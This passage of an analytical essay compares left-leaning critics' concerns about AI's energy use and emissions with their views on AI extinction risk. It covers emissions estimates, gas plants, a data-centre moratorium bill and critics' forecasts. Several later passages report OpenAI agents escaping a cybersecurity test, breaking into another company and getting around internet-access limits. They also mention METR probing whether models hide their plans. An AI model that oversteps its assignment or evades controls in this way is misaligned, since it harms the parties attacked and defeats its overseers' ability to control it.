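In 2022 she and two colleagues measured the carbon emissions from training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The electricity used directly in training caused about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Including the manufacture of the equipment and its idle power use raised the total to about 50 tonnes. An outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of almost the same size, was about 500 tonnes. Most of the difference came from the power supply, because BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where electricity is largely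 nuclear.

The following year she and other colleagues ran 88 models on ten kinds of task. Generating 1,000 images took 2.9 kilowatt-hours on average, more than a thousand times what it took to sort 1,000 pieces of text into categories. Energy use depends so much on the task that a single figure for "an AI query" means little. The IEA says that in newer systems, a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time, while video, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more than a simple text query.

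Luccioni could do this only with models she could run herself. For the most popular chatbots, outsiders rely on what the companies choose to publish, so she has called for disclosure and helped develop energy ratings for models, like the labels on refrigerators.

The most famous number in this field is much less reliable. Andy Masley, a blogger who used to teach physics, traces it to a 2019 article in MIT Technology Review, which reported that training a single AI model could emit as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes. It came from a study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Google had tried out thousands of designs for a translation model, and the study put the emissions from that search at 284 tonnes. Masley says this was about 90 times too high because the researchers made three wrong assumptions:

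- They assumed that Google trained every candidate at full size, but it had tested small, cheap versions and scaled up the winner.
- They assumed standard graphics chips, when Google used its own specialised ones.
- They assumed an average data centre, which then used about 60% extra electricity for cooling and other overheads. Google's used closer to 10% extra.

The original papers support most of this. David Patterson and colleagues, mainly at Google, published the correction in April 2021 and put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. But they calculated that the estimate was about 19 times too high for an average organisation. The remaining factor of nearly five reflects Google's more efficient equipment and cleaner power. So the larger error came from misunderstanding the search, and much of the rest came from guessing about equipment whose power use Google hadn't published.

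The Massachusetts team put the emissions from one training run of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, at well under a tonne. They didn't present 284 tonnes as the figure for an ordinary model, but the headline left out that distinction.

Masley is a little hard on "Stochastic Parrots", which he says treats the inflated numbers as the typical emissions from training. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues used the 284-tonne figure, but they said it involved a search for designs and also gave the much smaller figure for BERT. They published a month before the correction. Nobody has updated the paper since, which is a fair complaint.

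People on the other side of the argument repeated the figure too. In *AI emissions are fueling a new doomerism. This time it's climate change*, Xing and Monck (2023) mocked worry about AI's energy use as a new "doomer narrative". Yet they gave 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model, more than two years after the correction. They also wrote that AI's footprint was approaching 1% of global emissions, about twice the IEA's figure for all data centres a year later.

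Some news reports still overstate data centres' energy use by confusing electricity with energy. The Star, carrying a news agency report, said data centres would use about 3% of the world's energy by 2030. The IEA's figure is 3% of electricity, which makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use.

Mittelstadt and Wachter's claim that computing now accounts for more emissions than aviation has a similar problem. It may be true if computing includes phones, televisions, networks and the factories that make them. But they made the claim in an essay about AI, which is a small part of computing.

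To her credit, Luccioni has applied her standard to her own side. In 2025 she and three colleagues, including Emma Strubell, who led the Massachusetts study, traced how rough estimates of AI's footprint lost their context and became misinformation. They blamed this partly on how little companies publish.

Present emissions and the forecasts for 2030 pass the critics' test fairly easily. They are based on physical equipment, and the IEA's forecast has held up well in its first year. The claim that AI is pushing the world towards climate collapse has much weaker support. Dylan Baker listed "climate collapse" among the things AI is making worse, which is true in the sense that every tonne of emissions adds to warming. But data centres add thousandths of a degree, and it remains as uncertain as ever whether warming would lead to collapse. Anyone who wants a well-supported mechanism before taking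 AI extinction seriously should recognise that data centres contribute little to the climate worst case.

### What Masley is worried about

Masley writes that he isn't invested in the building of data centres, and he considers AI risk "real and serious". He says he leaves Senator Bernie Sanders out of his history of the data-centre panic because Sanders talks about data centres mainly in terms of AI risk, and Masley doesn't want to criticise people's plans for dealing with that risk when he has none of his own. He doubts that local opposition to data centres will help.

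So his position is nearly the opposite of the climate-only critics', because he accepts that AI poses an extinction risk and plays down the harm from its energy use and emissions. He does care about climate change, though. He is a vegan who thinks people should focus on cleaning up the electricity grid instead of making tiny changes to their habits.

His best argument is that people should divide the emissions from training a model by the number of people who use it. Nobody judges a can of Coke by the emissions of every can in the world, and hundreds of millions of people use the leading models. Emissions per user are a good measure of whether a product is wasteful, but its effect on the climate depends on total emissions. A billion people who each use little energy can together require many new gas plants.

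### Grids, rivers and missing data

Data centres can have large local effects even if their share of world emissions is small. They will drive about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand by 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. IEA projections from 2025 attribute nearly half of the growth in the United States to them. Duke Energy expects data centres and other large customers to account for more than 80% of the new demand it has to meet in North Carolina (Greenwood 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The state's attorney general argues that households shouldn't pay for the wires and power stations.

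Whether data centres raise other customers' bills depends on the place. The IEA explains that a steady new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs if the grid has spare capacity, but can raise them if supply is tight. Data centres are particularly hard to plan for because developers build them faster than utilities can build power lines, and often initially request a bigger connection than they need.

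Complaints about water vary just as much. Masley says the most widely shared story about data centres and water, from the New York Times, concerns damage apparently caused by construction, such as sediment or blasting, and not by water used for cooling. This is a fair correction of one story, but it doesn't address the objections of people in dry regions to the cooling itself. Klein quotes their slogan, "Your cloud is not more important than our river."

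Settling many of these disputes requires figures that the companies hold. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the November outlook, says the IEA had to estimate the industry's electricity use from shipments of AI servers and satellite pictures of 93 large sites. The agency, like Luccioni, wants companies to disclose more. METR's investigators faced the same problem at OpenAI. Outsiders trying to find out how much water a data centre uses have an obvious reason to support those trying to find out whether a model hides its plans, and vice versa.

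### A new market for gas

AI's small share of emissions doesn't refute Klein's argument, which is about what the boom does for the fossil-fuel industry. She says the industry was panicking because solar power had become cheaper than gas and big economies such as India, Pakistan and China were getting serious about electrification. Donald Trump could repeal climate rules but couldn't create customers. AI created new demand, which she calls a "lifeline". She describes an economy supported by three groups: technology companies that need power, fossil-fuel companies that need buyers, and states that want AI for their armies and police.

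Good evidence supports part of this. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Mint reports that the IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American AI data centres, and coal about half of that for China's. By August 2026, developers had plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's total gas capacity.

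Most of those plants will probably never run. If they all ran half the time, they would emit roughly 300 million tonnes a year, close to what the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. In April the IEA found that about a fifth of the American projects to generate gas power on site had started clearing land or building. It expected 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States.

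The market is very concentrated. TRT Haber reports 11 gigawatts of similar plans in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world. In the European Union, the IEA expects data centres to get about 70% of their electricity from renewables. It also concluded from share prices that AI demand is too small to lift the energy sector as a whole, though makers of gas turbines have gained.

Klein is therefore right that AI has given gas a new market in the United States, though "lifeline" is too strong for the fossil-fuel industry worldwide. Even so, gas plants built for AI are more worrying than the emissions figures suggest, because they can run for decades, and their owners will want to run them whether or not AI still needs the power.

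### Can a bubble warm the planet?

In the same interview, Klein calls the boom a bubble. She says the companies have built far too much and that "there is no market for what they have just built". This is in tension with her warning about emissions, because if hardly anybody wants the product at its real price, the companies should run out of money and the buildings should stop using power.

Both claims can be true for several years, because emissions depend on electricity use, not on whether the computing is useful. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts, which The Star compares to 100,000 households, would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year if it ran continuously on gas. Investors only need to believe in the product long enough to pay for construction. Britain got much of its railway network this way, in a bubble that ruined many of the investors. Five technology companies now invest more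 than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

Someone who thinks that AI is mostly hype can consistently forecast rising emissions, because investment can drive wasteful growth even if the machines aren't capable. That growth is not evidence that the machines are becoming dangerous.

The two claims are harder to combine over ten years. The IEA warns that the pace of building depends on what investors expect to earn. If the bubble burst in 2027, the forecast of 350 million tonnes for 2035 would probably be much too high. Klein partly answers this by arguing that governments will keep buying "faulty tech because they are afraid of being left behind". That could sustain demand for a time, but she would need to show that governments will spend on the scale that investors do now.

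Her claim that there is no market has also become less plausible. The IEA reports that the main providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in about a year. Higher revenue doesn't mean the companies are profitable, and they are still spending enormous sums. But growing sales weaken the case for a bubble and give more reason to worry about emissions.

The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, it could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Data centres themselves will use well under 1% of the world's energy in 2030. AI's largest climate effect may therefore come from the growth it brings if it works, though efficiency savings could offset much of that effect, and the IEA thinks energy policy matters far more. Critics who expect AI to fail have less reason to fear its effect on the climate than those who expect it to succeed.

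People who expect superhuman AI soon should be slower to dismiss AI's energy use and emissions, because if they are right about how much work it will do, the IEA's forecasts are probably too low.

### The moratorium bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that addresses both concerns. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The government would have to review AI products before release, partly to ensure they didn't threaten "the future of humanity". New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and local communities could reject them. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy use, water use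 and emissions, which is much of what Luccioni has asked for.

The sponsors gave different reasons. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders said that a handful of billionaires should not make decisions that will reshape the economy, democracy and "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, then of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". She seems to mean damage to society rather than the death of everyone.

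The difference grew in June, when Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version with nine co-sponsors. Sanders's release had listed the future of humanity among the things to protect. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead.

The Senate bill mentions the climate only among its conditions for lifting the ban. The findings at the start quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, along with many predictions about lost jobs. They also mention how much electricity one data centre in Louisiana will use.

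Both bills were still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) and *US HB9442* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the proposal is unlikely to pass because the administration wants to build data centers faster. The bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Congress has been more interested in who pays for data centres' energy. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on these costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it in September because its protections were optional, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to open debate on a much broader energy bill that would require AI companies to pay for their own power and grid connections.

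Voters seem to worry about both AI data centres and extinction risk. In the November elections, they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). The article also cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

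Sanders has moved further towards the view that AI could cause human extinction. On 2 December he called AI a national emergency that threatens "the very future existence of the human race", as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports. He spoke after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems. He said "I would rather be safe than sorry", the precautionary argument that climate campaigners have used for decades.

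The alliance may not last if either side succeeds. If every new data centre ran on solar power and batteries, Klein would lose much of her case against them, but anyone who fears loss of control would be just as worried. If researchers found a way to build very capable AI on a small, efficient computer, emissions would fall, but the risk of losing control might well grow because there would be no large data centre for anyone to block.

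## Have the critics' views changed as AI has advanced?

Several of the critics' claims about what AI can't do are as easy to check as a one-year forecast of its electricity use, and by late 2026 there were plenty of results to check them against.

Critics who reject a danger for lack of evidence should change their minds at least a little when relevant evidence arrives. Luccioni's phrase "very hypothetical" expresses this kind of objection, as does Jecker and colleagues' complaint that forecasters of catastrophe have nothing empirical to draw on. Klein objects that AI gives fossil-fuel companies new customers, and she should not drop that objection because of how a model performs on ability tests.

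Bender's main argument is that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", a line Dan Kagan-Kans quotes in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay in Transformer. If she is right, she has no need to revise the claim as models' output improves. But in that case the claim is no basis for predicting what the next model will be able to do, and people often use it as one.

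### How have the forecasts done?

The clearest forecast appeared in autumn 2025 in n+1, a left-wing American magazine of politics and literature. It was that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Other critics made claims that people can at least partly check:

- Bender and Hanna told readers of *The AI Con* that AI would not replace their jobs but would make them much worse.
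- The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program" in December 2025. He said that bosses were replacing productive workers with "janky AI" that would itself disappear.
- Gita Jackson, a self-described "hard leftist", wrote in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that language models can't reason. Jackson's example was that they often fail to count the Rs in "strawberry".

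The forecast that AI progress would stall has held up badly. Kagan-Kans points out that three much stronger models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, came out within weeks of it. He thinks they were the first that could change daily life. That is a matter of opinion, but later results also count against the forecast.

Programmers, for example, now give AI some of their hardest problems. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a book review from September 2026, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give a problem that has stumped his team to Claude, Anthropic's model. When he does, Claude produces an impressive solution within minutes. This is only an anecdote, but Jacobin is a socialist magazine and has no reason to flatter Anthropic.

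OpenAI released what it described as ten AI-generated solutions to hard, unsolved mathematics problems. In *Working 9 to Hype*, an August episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a Scientific American report in which mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct. As Bender summarised it, OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on these problems for a decade, but its solutions combined recent work by people it hadn't cited. That is a serious complaint about credit, and it makes the achievement smaller, but it doesn't dispute that the proofs are correct. Mathematicians often solve open problems by combining other people's recent results, and few people would expect a program that guesses words to be able to do this.

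The bubble hasn't burst either. Anthropic's revenue grew sharply in 2026, and its share sale in November set a record. The bubble could still burst, since revenue isn't profit. In June, Bender and Hanna used *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* to discuss what to do when it does. But n+1 forecast the burst without giving a date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong and will deserve little credit if it eventually comes true.

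The critics' arguments about jobs have held up better. Bender and Hanna argue that companies blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons, and one of their examples is fairly convincing. When Meta cut about a tenth of its staff in May 2026, its head of personnel wrote that this would help "offset the other investments we're making". The company planned to spend at least $125 billion on AI that year, so it may have cut the jobs to help pay for data centres rather than because AI could do the work. But Bender goes too far when she says of companies' claims to have automated the work, "it's never true". Jacobin's engineer still has his job, but he now feels replaceable and has some reason to.

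Jackson's strawberry test was never a good one, because a system that miscounts letters may still be able to break into a company's servers. Chatbots were notorious for miscounting letters in 2024, largely because models process text in chunks of several letters at a time.

### Did the left settle on "autocomplete"?

Kagan-Kans argues that the American left has convinced itself that AI merely predicts the next word, and so treats questions about AI's present and future abilities as settled. His main evidence is a passage each from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all of which have left-wing or liberal readers. The Nation's writer, for instance, said that AI knows things only in the way a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Kagan-Kans also cites Doctorow and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes, and he traces the idea to "Stochastic Parrots",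 which researchers have cited about 8,000 times.

Kagan-Kans also offers an explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone to work in industry, partly because they need its computing power. Peer review is also slow, so a published paper may describe models that are a generation or two old. People who trust universities and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from sceptics. He adds that the same sorting has probably made industry too optimistic.

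Kagan-Kans's four quotations are thin evidence about a movement, especially since he chose them to support his own argument. He names exceptions, such as Bernie Sanders and Matt Bruenig, the founder of a left-wing think tank. Jacobin is another. In 2026 it published both Seymour's attack on AI "doomsaying" and a respectful review of *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely's book about the companies racing to replace human labour. A historian commenting on Kagan-Kans's essay said that humanities scholars worry mainly about students who use AI before learning to do the work themselves, not about whether AI works.

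Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who sympathises with the Luddites, replied the following week in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing that Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to successful local campaigns against data centres and to majority support for AI laws in several states. He argued that much of this comes from left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy supplies and artists. He wondered whether people who accuse the left of ignorance really want to change the terms of the debate. He also called Transformer an "effective altruist AI newsletter", and effective altruists are prominent among those who fear extinction by AI.

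Voters passed nearly every measure restricting data centres in the November elections, which suggests that Merchant read public opinion correctly. But he and Kagan-Kans are mostly answering different questions, because a movement can win elections even if it is wrong about a technology. They disagree less about the technology than the titles of their pieces suggest. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant said he wouldn't call AI useless, and that there isn't much dispute that it can write code.

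Jackson gave a blunter reply to Kagan-Kans's argument that predicting the next word stops being simple when a system does it trillions of times in training: "It's still math." But a climate model is also math. It divides the air and the sea into boxes and repeats fairly simple sums billions of times, and people who worry about warming don't trust its forecasts any less for that. Jackson is right, however, that Kagan-Kans gives no evidence for his claim that training forces a model to build representations of the world.

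Jackson's other argument is stronger. Jackson writes that the left asks whether AI improves people's lives and livelihoods, and that so far it has done so only for those getting rich from it. That may be too sweeping, but more capable models wouldn't refute the objection and might well strengthen it.

Catherine Bracy works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she calls Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She thinks the left talks about corporate power and algorithmic bias when people want to know what AI will do to their children, their relationships and their sense of who they are. In her view, the left can't tell them a convincing story about AI when it has already called the technology unimportant.

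Bracy also says that, politically, it doesn't matter whether AGI is near. That argument works for a law on workplace surveillance, which is worth having either way, but not for extinction, because the danger depends on how capable the systems become and how soon. She helped write a declaration at a conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute, but complains that AI safety groups keep their harshest criticism for people like her.

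### Is this like denying climate change?

Kagan-Kans compares the left's dismissal of AI with the right's dismissal of climate change twenty years ago. In both cases, he says, people take a description of the mechanism as proof that it doesn't matter. Carbon dioxide can heat the planet because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't, even though its 0.04% share of the air sounds far too small. Similarly, "it just predicts the next word" makes a language model sound feeble because it leaves out what good prediction requires.

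This part of the comparison is sound, and it should bother critics who have had to answer the 0.04% argument themselves. But physicists can calculate roughly how much heat the extra carbon dioxide traps, while nobody can calculate from the rule "predict the next word" what a trained model will be able to do, so people have to build the model to find out. The rule doesn't show whether AI is harmless or dangerous.

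The rest of the comparison is much weaker. Denying that people are warming the planet means disagreeing with nearly all the research and with public measurements, whereas prominent AI researchers disagree about extinction risk. Hinton takes it seriously and LeCun dismisses it. Climate deniers also sided with a rich industry against scientists, while AI's critics distrust claims that come partly from a rich industry. Kagan-Kans accepts that this distrust is reasonable and quotes Bruenig, who says technology companies spent the decade before language models fixated on cryptocurrencies that appear to be useless.

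The word "denial" also blurs the difference between levels of harm. Insisting in late 2026 that AI can't write useful code is like insisting that the world hasn't warmed. But someone who accepts that AI is powerful and doubts that it will kill everyone is more like Burgess and colleagues, who accept warming and think that talk of catastrophe is often overdone. Calling them climate deniers would be absurd. Kagan-Kans's complaint is almost entirely about people who deny what AI can do, so it isn't a good argument against people who doubt that AI will cause extinction.

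Bender had rejected the label a month before his essay appeared. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) answered Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company and had written about "AI denialism", and Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who thinks critics have left the conversation. She replied that she and Hanna had written a book to redirect the conversation towards present harms. Activists, teachers and trade unionists who resist AI are also taking part in it, on their own terms.

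Mollick had also invited critics to try as hard as they could to make AI work, since science calls for stringent tests. Bender answered "No, thank you", because it isn't her job to test companies' products for them. It is reasonable for her not to run the tests herself, just as most people who worry about warming rely on temperature readings taken by others. But she makes strong claims about what these systems are, so she needs to take account of other people's tests.

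### What did they say about the events of 2026?

Bender and Hanna had made their views plain before the July attack on Hugging Face. In *AGI* (2025), they called *AI 2027* an "elaborate science fiction scenario". In February 2026, they dismissed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "pure 'AI' hype" in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In May, they mocked Sanders's "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), after he hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat.

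The attack didn't visibly change their minds. On 3 August Bender and Hanna recorded an episode about OpenAI's "cyber incident" (the quotation marks are theirs) and Sam Altman's claim that the singularity, when machines outrun human understanding, had already arrived. They promised to tear apart the latest claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". Altman's claim was easy to criticise, but the agents didn't need to be conscious to break into another company, and METR's findings, published later that month, didn't depend on their being conscious.

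A week after that episode they were still calling language models "synthetic text extruding machines". In November they accused leading Democrats of deepening their ties with the technology industry and with "'AI safety' grifters". OpenAI's pauses don't appear in the published notes for their episodes from August to mid-November, though they may have mentioned the pauses on air. The notes do include one disagreement, the economist Daron Acemoglu's rejection of the "stochastic parrots" framing, which they list under "Fresh AI Hell", a segment mostly for bad news.

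METR's investigation also partly meets Bender and Hanna's 2024 complaint that outsiders couldn't test OpenAI's claims. METR's access was imperfect, but the investigation was much closer to what the two had asked for, and its findings deserve a response.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS in September that the tale of machines going rogue was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem (*What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, 2026). In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, she blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the attack. She added that it suits the company to credit its models with autonomy or intent, because this excuses the company and makes the models seem powerful. The law professor Kate Klonick had similarly argued in July that self-serving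 hype steers regulators towards the wrong remedies (*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, 2026).

Khlaaf is right that OpenAI was responsible, and talk of rogue machines can obscure that, though NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, did attribute the account to OpenAI. But OpenAI can be at fault for bad engineering and its models can still be dangerous. Agents that knowingly go beyond their assignment are worth worrying about whether or not we call that "intent", since a heat-seeking missile is dangerous without having intentions.

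If Khlaaf is right that basic engineering is enough to prevent such incidents, they should stop once OpenAI takes it seriously. In September, after weeks of pauses and stricter controls, another of the company's agents got around limits on its internet access. Khlaaf could reply that OpenAI still hadn't done the basic engineering, and she may be right. But if a leading company can't manage it even after a public embarrassment, knowing that it would work isn't very reassuring.

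Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, called the days after the attack "a big week for AI denialism". He said the arguments he was criticising all serve as "invitations to stop thinking about AI". He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The charge doesn't fit Khlaaf, who had clearly thought about the attack and wanted OpenAI to answer for it, though it better describes people who stop reading once they hear the word "hype".

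Other critics' best-known statements predate the attack, so they can't show whether it changed their minds. Luccioni called AI extinction "very hypothetical" in 2023. Klein went on Bender and Hanna's podcast in February 2026, five months before the attack, to discuss how "glitchy technology" supports imperialism. Sanders has probably moved furthest of anyone on the climate-concerned left, but he was already warning of existential danger in December 2025.

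### How far should a sceptic move?

Changing one's mind a little can be hard to see from outside. Suppose a critic puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 1 in 1,000. She decides that an attack like July's was three times as likely to happen if such a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to

0.001 × 3 ÷ (0.001 × 3 + 0.999) ≈ 0.003

or about 3 in 1,000. If she thought the attack ten times as likely, it would rise to about 1 in 100. She could triple her estimate and still call the danger extremely unlikely, as Richards and colleagues did in 2023. Nobody could tell from the phrase alone whether they had taken the attack into account. A critic who says the attack is no evidence at all has to believe that it was just as likely either way, which is hard to defend when the agents did roughly what people who fear loss of control had predicted.

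The results in programming and mathematics deserve much less weight as evidence that AI will cause extinction. A system that proves better theorems isn't more likely to disobey for that reason, and it might help people find the flaws that an attacker would use. Capability is only one part of the argument for extinction. Progress since 2023 has seriously weakened one reason for dismissing the danger, the belief that AI systems were too limited to matter. But it is no evidence that a loss of control would kill everyone, and people who treat every new test record as a step towards doom are also mistaken.

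## Do the critics hold both risks to the same standard?

A critic can respond reasonably to every new result about AI and still have set the bar for AI too high in the first place. Her vocabulary won't reveal this, since "speculative" describes extinction from warming as well as it describes extinction from AI. Three tests are more useful:

- The level test: does she compare the same level of each risk, such as extinction with extinction?
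- The swap test: would she accept her own objection to AI risk if somebody aimed it at a climate worst case?
- The evidence test: has she said what would change her mind?

Failing one of these tests doesn't prove a double standard. Someone deciding how to spend money this year may have good reason to compare a present harm with a possible one, and hardly anyone in this dispute publishes what would change their mind. The swap test comes closest to what people mean by a double standard, but it only works on a critic who has made a claim about a climate worst case. A critic whose concern about warming rests entirely on measured heat deaths and ruined harvests can consistently ask for similar measurements of harm from AI.

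### "It sounds like science fiction"

An argument on Twitter illustrates the swap test. Garrison Lovely shared his Jacobin article, which urged socialists to care about the long-term future and mentioned AI risk. Nathan Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, replied. A blog post called *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk* paraphrases his objection as saying that the risk sounds like science fiction. The blogger answered that warming of more than 5 °C and nuclear war also sound like science fiction, yet Robinson takes both seriously.

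The swap answers the objection that an AI takeover sounds too strange to take seriously. How strange an idea sounds depends mostly on who is listening, and the blogger points out that a chatbot would have sounded like science fiction a generation ago. But the swap shows only that the objection is a bad one, not that an AI takeover is as credible a risk as 5 °C of warming, which physicists can trace from its causes, or nuclear war, for which the weapons already exist.

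Robinson's considered argument is better than the paraphrase. In *Defective Altruism* (Current Affairs, 2022), he wrote that stories of machines resisting shutdown read like "dystopian fiction", and that people who panic about "monsters under the bed" should first ask for proof. His reason was that physicists who thought an atomic bomb feasible could explain how to build one before it existed, whereas people who warn of superintelligence describe what it would do without showing that anybody could make it. He thought they used invented probabilities to make up for the missing theory.

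The blogger asked, "What evidence could convince him?" Robinson's comparison with the bomb suggests that a persuasive account of how to build such a machine could. That is a demanding condition for AI, because engineers have built the current models largely by trial and error and still can't explain much of what the models do. Someone could build a dangerous system before anybody could give Robinson that account.

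He wasn't complacent about AI either, though he dismissed the "imaginary future death-robot". He expected computers to do astonishing things within his lifetime, feared swarms of autonomous military drones and thought AI would make it easier for ordinary people to produce dangerous weapons. The argument about misuse starts from that last point.

In the same essay, Robinson wrote that capitalism creates "species-threatening climate change". He quoted 80,000 Hours as saying that nothing in the IPCC's report suggests warming will destroy civilisation, and that even 13 °C probably wouldn't directly cause human extinction. He replied that "the claims about climate science here are not correct", but didn't say which ones. 80,000 Hours is right about the IPCC report. If Robinson meant that warming threatens to wipe out humanity, he needed to explain how, as he demanded of people who fear AI.

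Only one adjective and one aside suggest that this is a double standard. "Species-threatening" could refer to other species, and Robinson says in the essay that he doesn't much mind whether humans go extinct ("Let the manatees have the planet, I say!"). The following spring, in the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Émile P. Torres told him that climate change was "almost certainly not going to result in human extinction", and Robinson didn't disagree. Someone who accepts that can still put climate first because of the damage climate change does to people now and to the next few generations, and Robinson mostly argued for it on those grounds.

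In that interview, Robinson and Torres also argued for focusing on near-term problems. Torres said that we are "clueless" about the world in a thousand or a million years, so we should work on things we do understand, such as poverty and climate change. Robinson said, "We'll deal with that future when we get to it." An oil executive could have used the same argument to dismiss warming forty years ago. Robinson can reply that he wants to protect the next few generations, and warming will hurt them. But many people who fear AI extinction expect the danger within the lifetimes of people already born. Our ignorance of the distant future is a good objection to some longtermist calculations, but it doesn't apply to these nearer-term fears.

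The blog post quotes a survey of AI researchers as giving a 10% chance of a bad outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction, but later tells readers to remember that experts put the risk of AI "wiping us out" at 10%. It also doesn't say what would persuade its author that the risk is small.

### What the other critics say about climate

| Critic | On climate | Level test | Swap test | Evidence test |
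|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | "Species-threatening" (2022) | Unclear | Appears to fail in 2022 | Partly passes |
| Richards and colleagues | Civilisational, "perhaps even existential" | Passes | Fails | Partly passes |
| Lazar and colleagues | "Catastrophic" change has very likely begun | Mismatched, but to rank urgency | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |
| Luccioni | Among the "very concrete, current risks" | Mismatched | No verdict | No verdict |
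| Bender and Hanna | AI adds to environmental damage | No comparison to judge | No verdict | Bender's main claim fails |
| Klein | AI's growth makes it harder to limit warming to about 2 °C | No comparison to judge | No verdict | No verdict |

"No verdict" applies to critics whose best-known arguments about AI don't rely on a climate worst case, so there is nothing to swap. It doesn't imply that they hold the two risks to different standards.

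Richards and colleagues fail the swap test more clearly than Robinson does. In their Noema essay, they ask exactly how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, and find "checkpoints" at which people could stop it. They then call climate change perhaps existential without giving a route to extinction or looking for checkpoints along it. Warming has many checkpoints, since people would have decades to cut emissions, move, change crops or try to cool the planet artificially. If checkpoints make AI extinction "extremely unlikely", they should make climate extinction unlikely too. Richards and colleagues could reply that governments have missed most of their many chances to stop warming. That is true, but it is also a reason to trust checkpoints less with AI.

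Lazar and colleagues do much better. They compare a climate catastrophe with extinction by AI, which is a mismatch, but they do so openly to ask which is more urgent. Their use of "catastrophic" is loose. Catastrophic climate change has begun if the word means severe damage, but certainly not if it means the loss of a quarter of humanity, as it does for Kemp and colleagues.

These critics take possible disasters seriously before they happen. They count nuclear war as an imminent threat because of the Russian invasion of Ukraine, so their standard is how soon a disaster might come. They don't quite say what would change their ranking, but it assumes that runaway AI awaits a scientific breakthrough, so evidence that no breakthrough is needed would count heavily with them.

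Lazar and his co-authors ask why anyone would trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we won't deal with today's. That argument is less comfortable when applied to climate change, where it would imply that a government which can't protect people from this summer's heatwave has no business planning for 2100. Climate campaigners reject that, because carbon dioxide emitted now will keep the planet warmer for centuries and waiting closes off choices. Lazar and his co-authors could answer that AI has no equivalent build-up. That was quite plausible in 2023, but it becomes less so as companies and armies come to depend on systems they would find hard to switch off.

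In 2023, Luccioni compared the two risks by asking whether each was already hurting people. This rule is consistent if applied evenly, but it may not be a good one, since applying it at an earlier date would have meant dismissing warming too.

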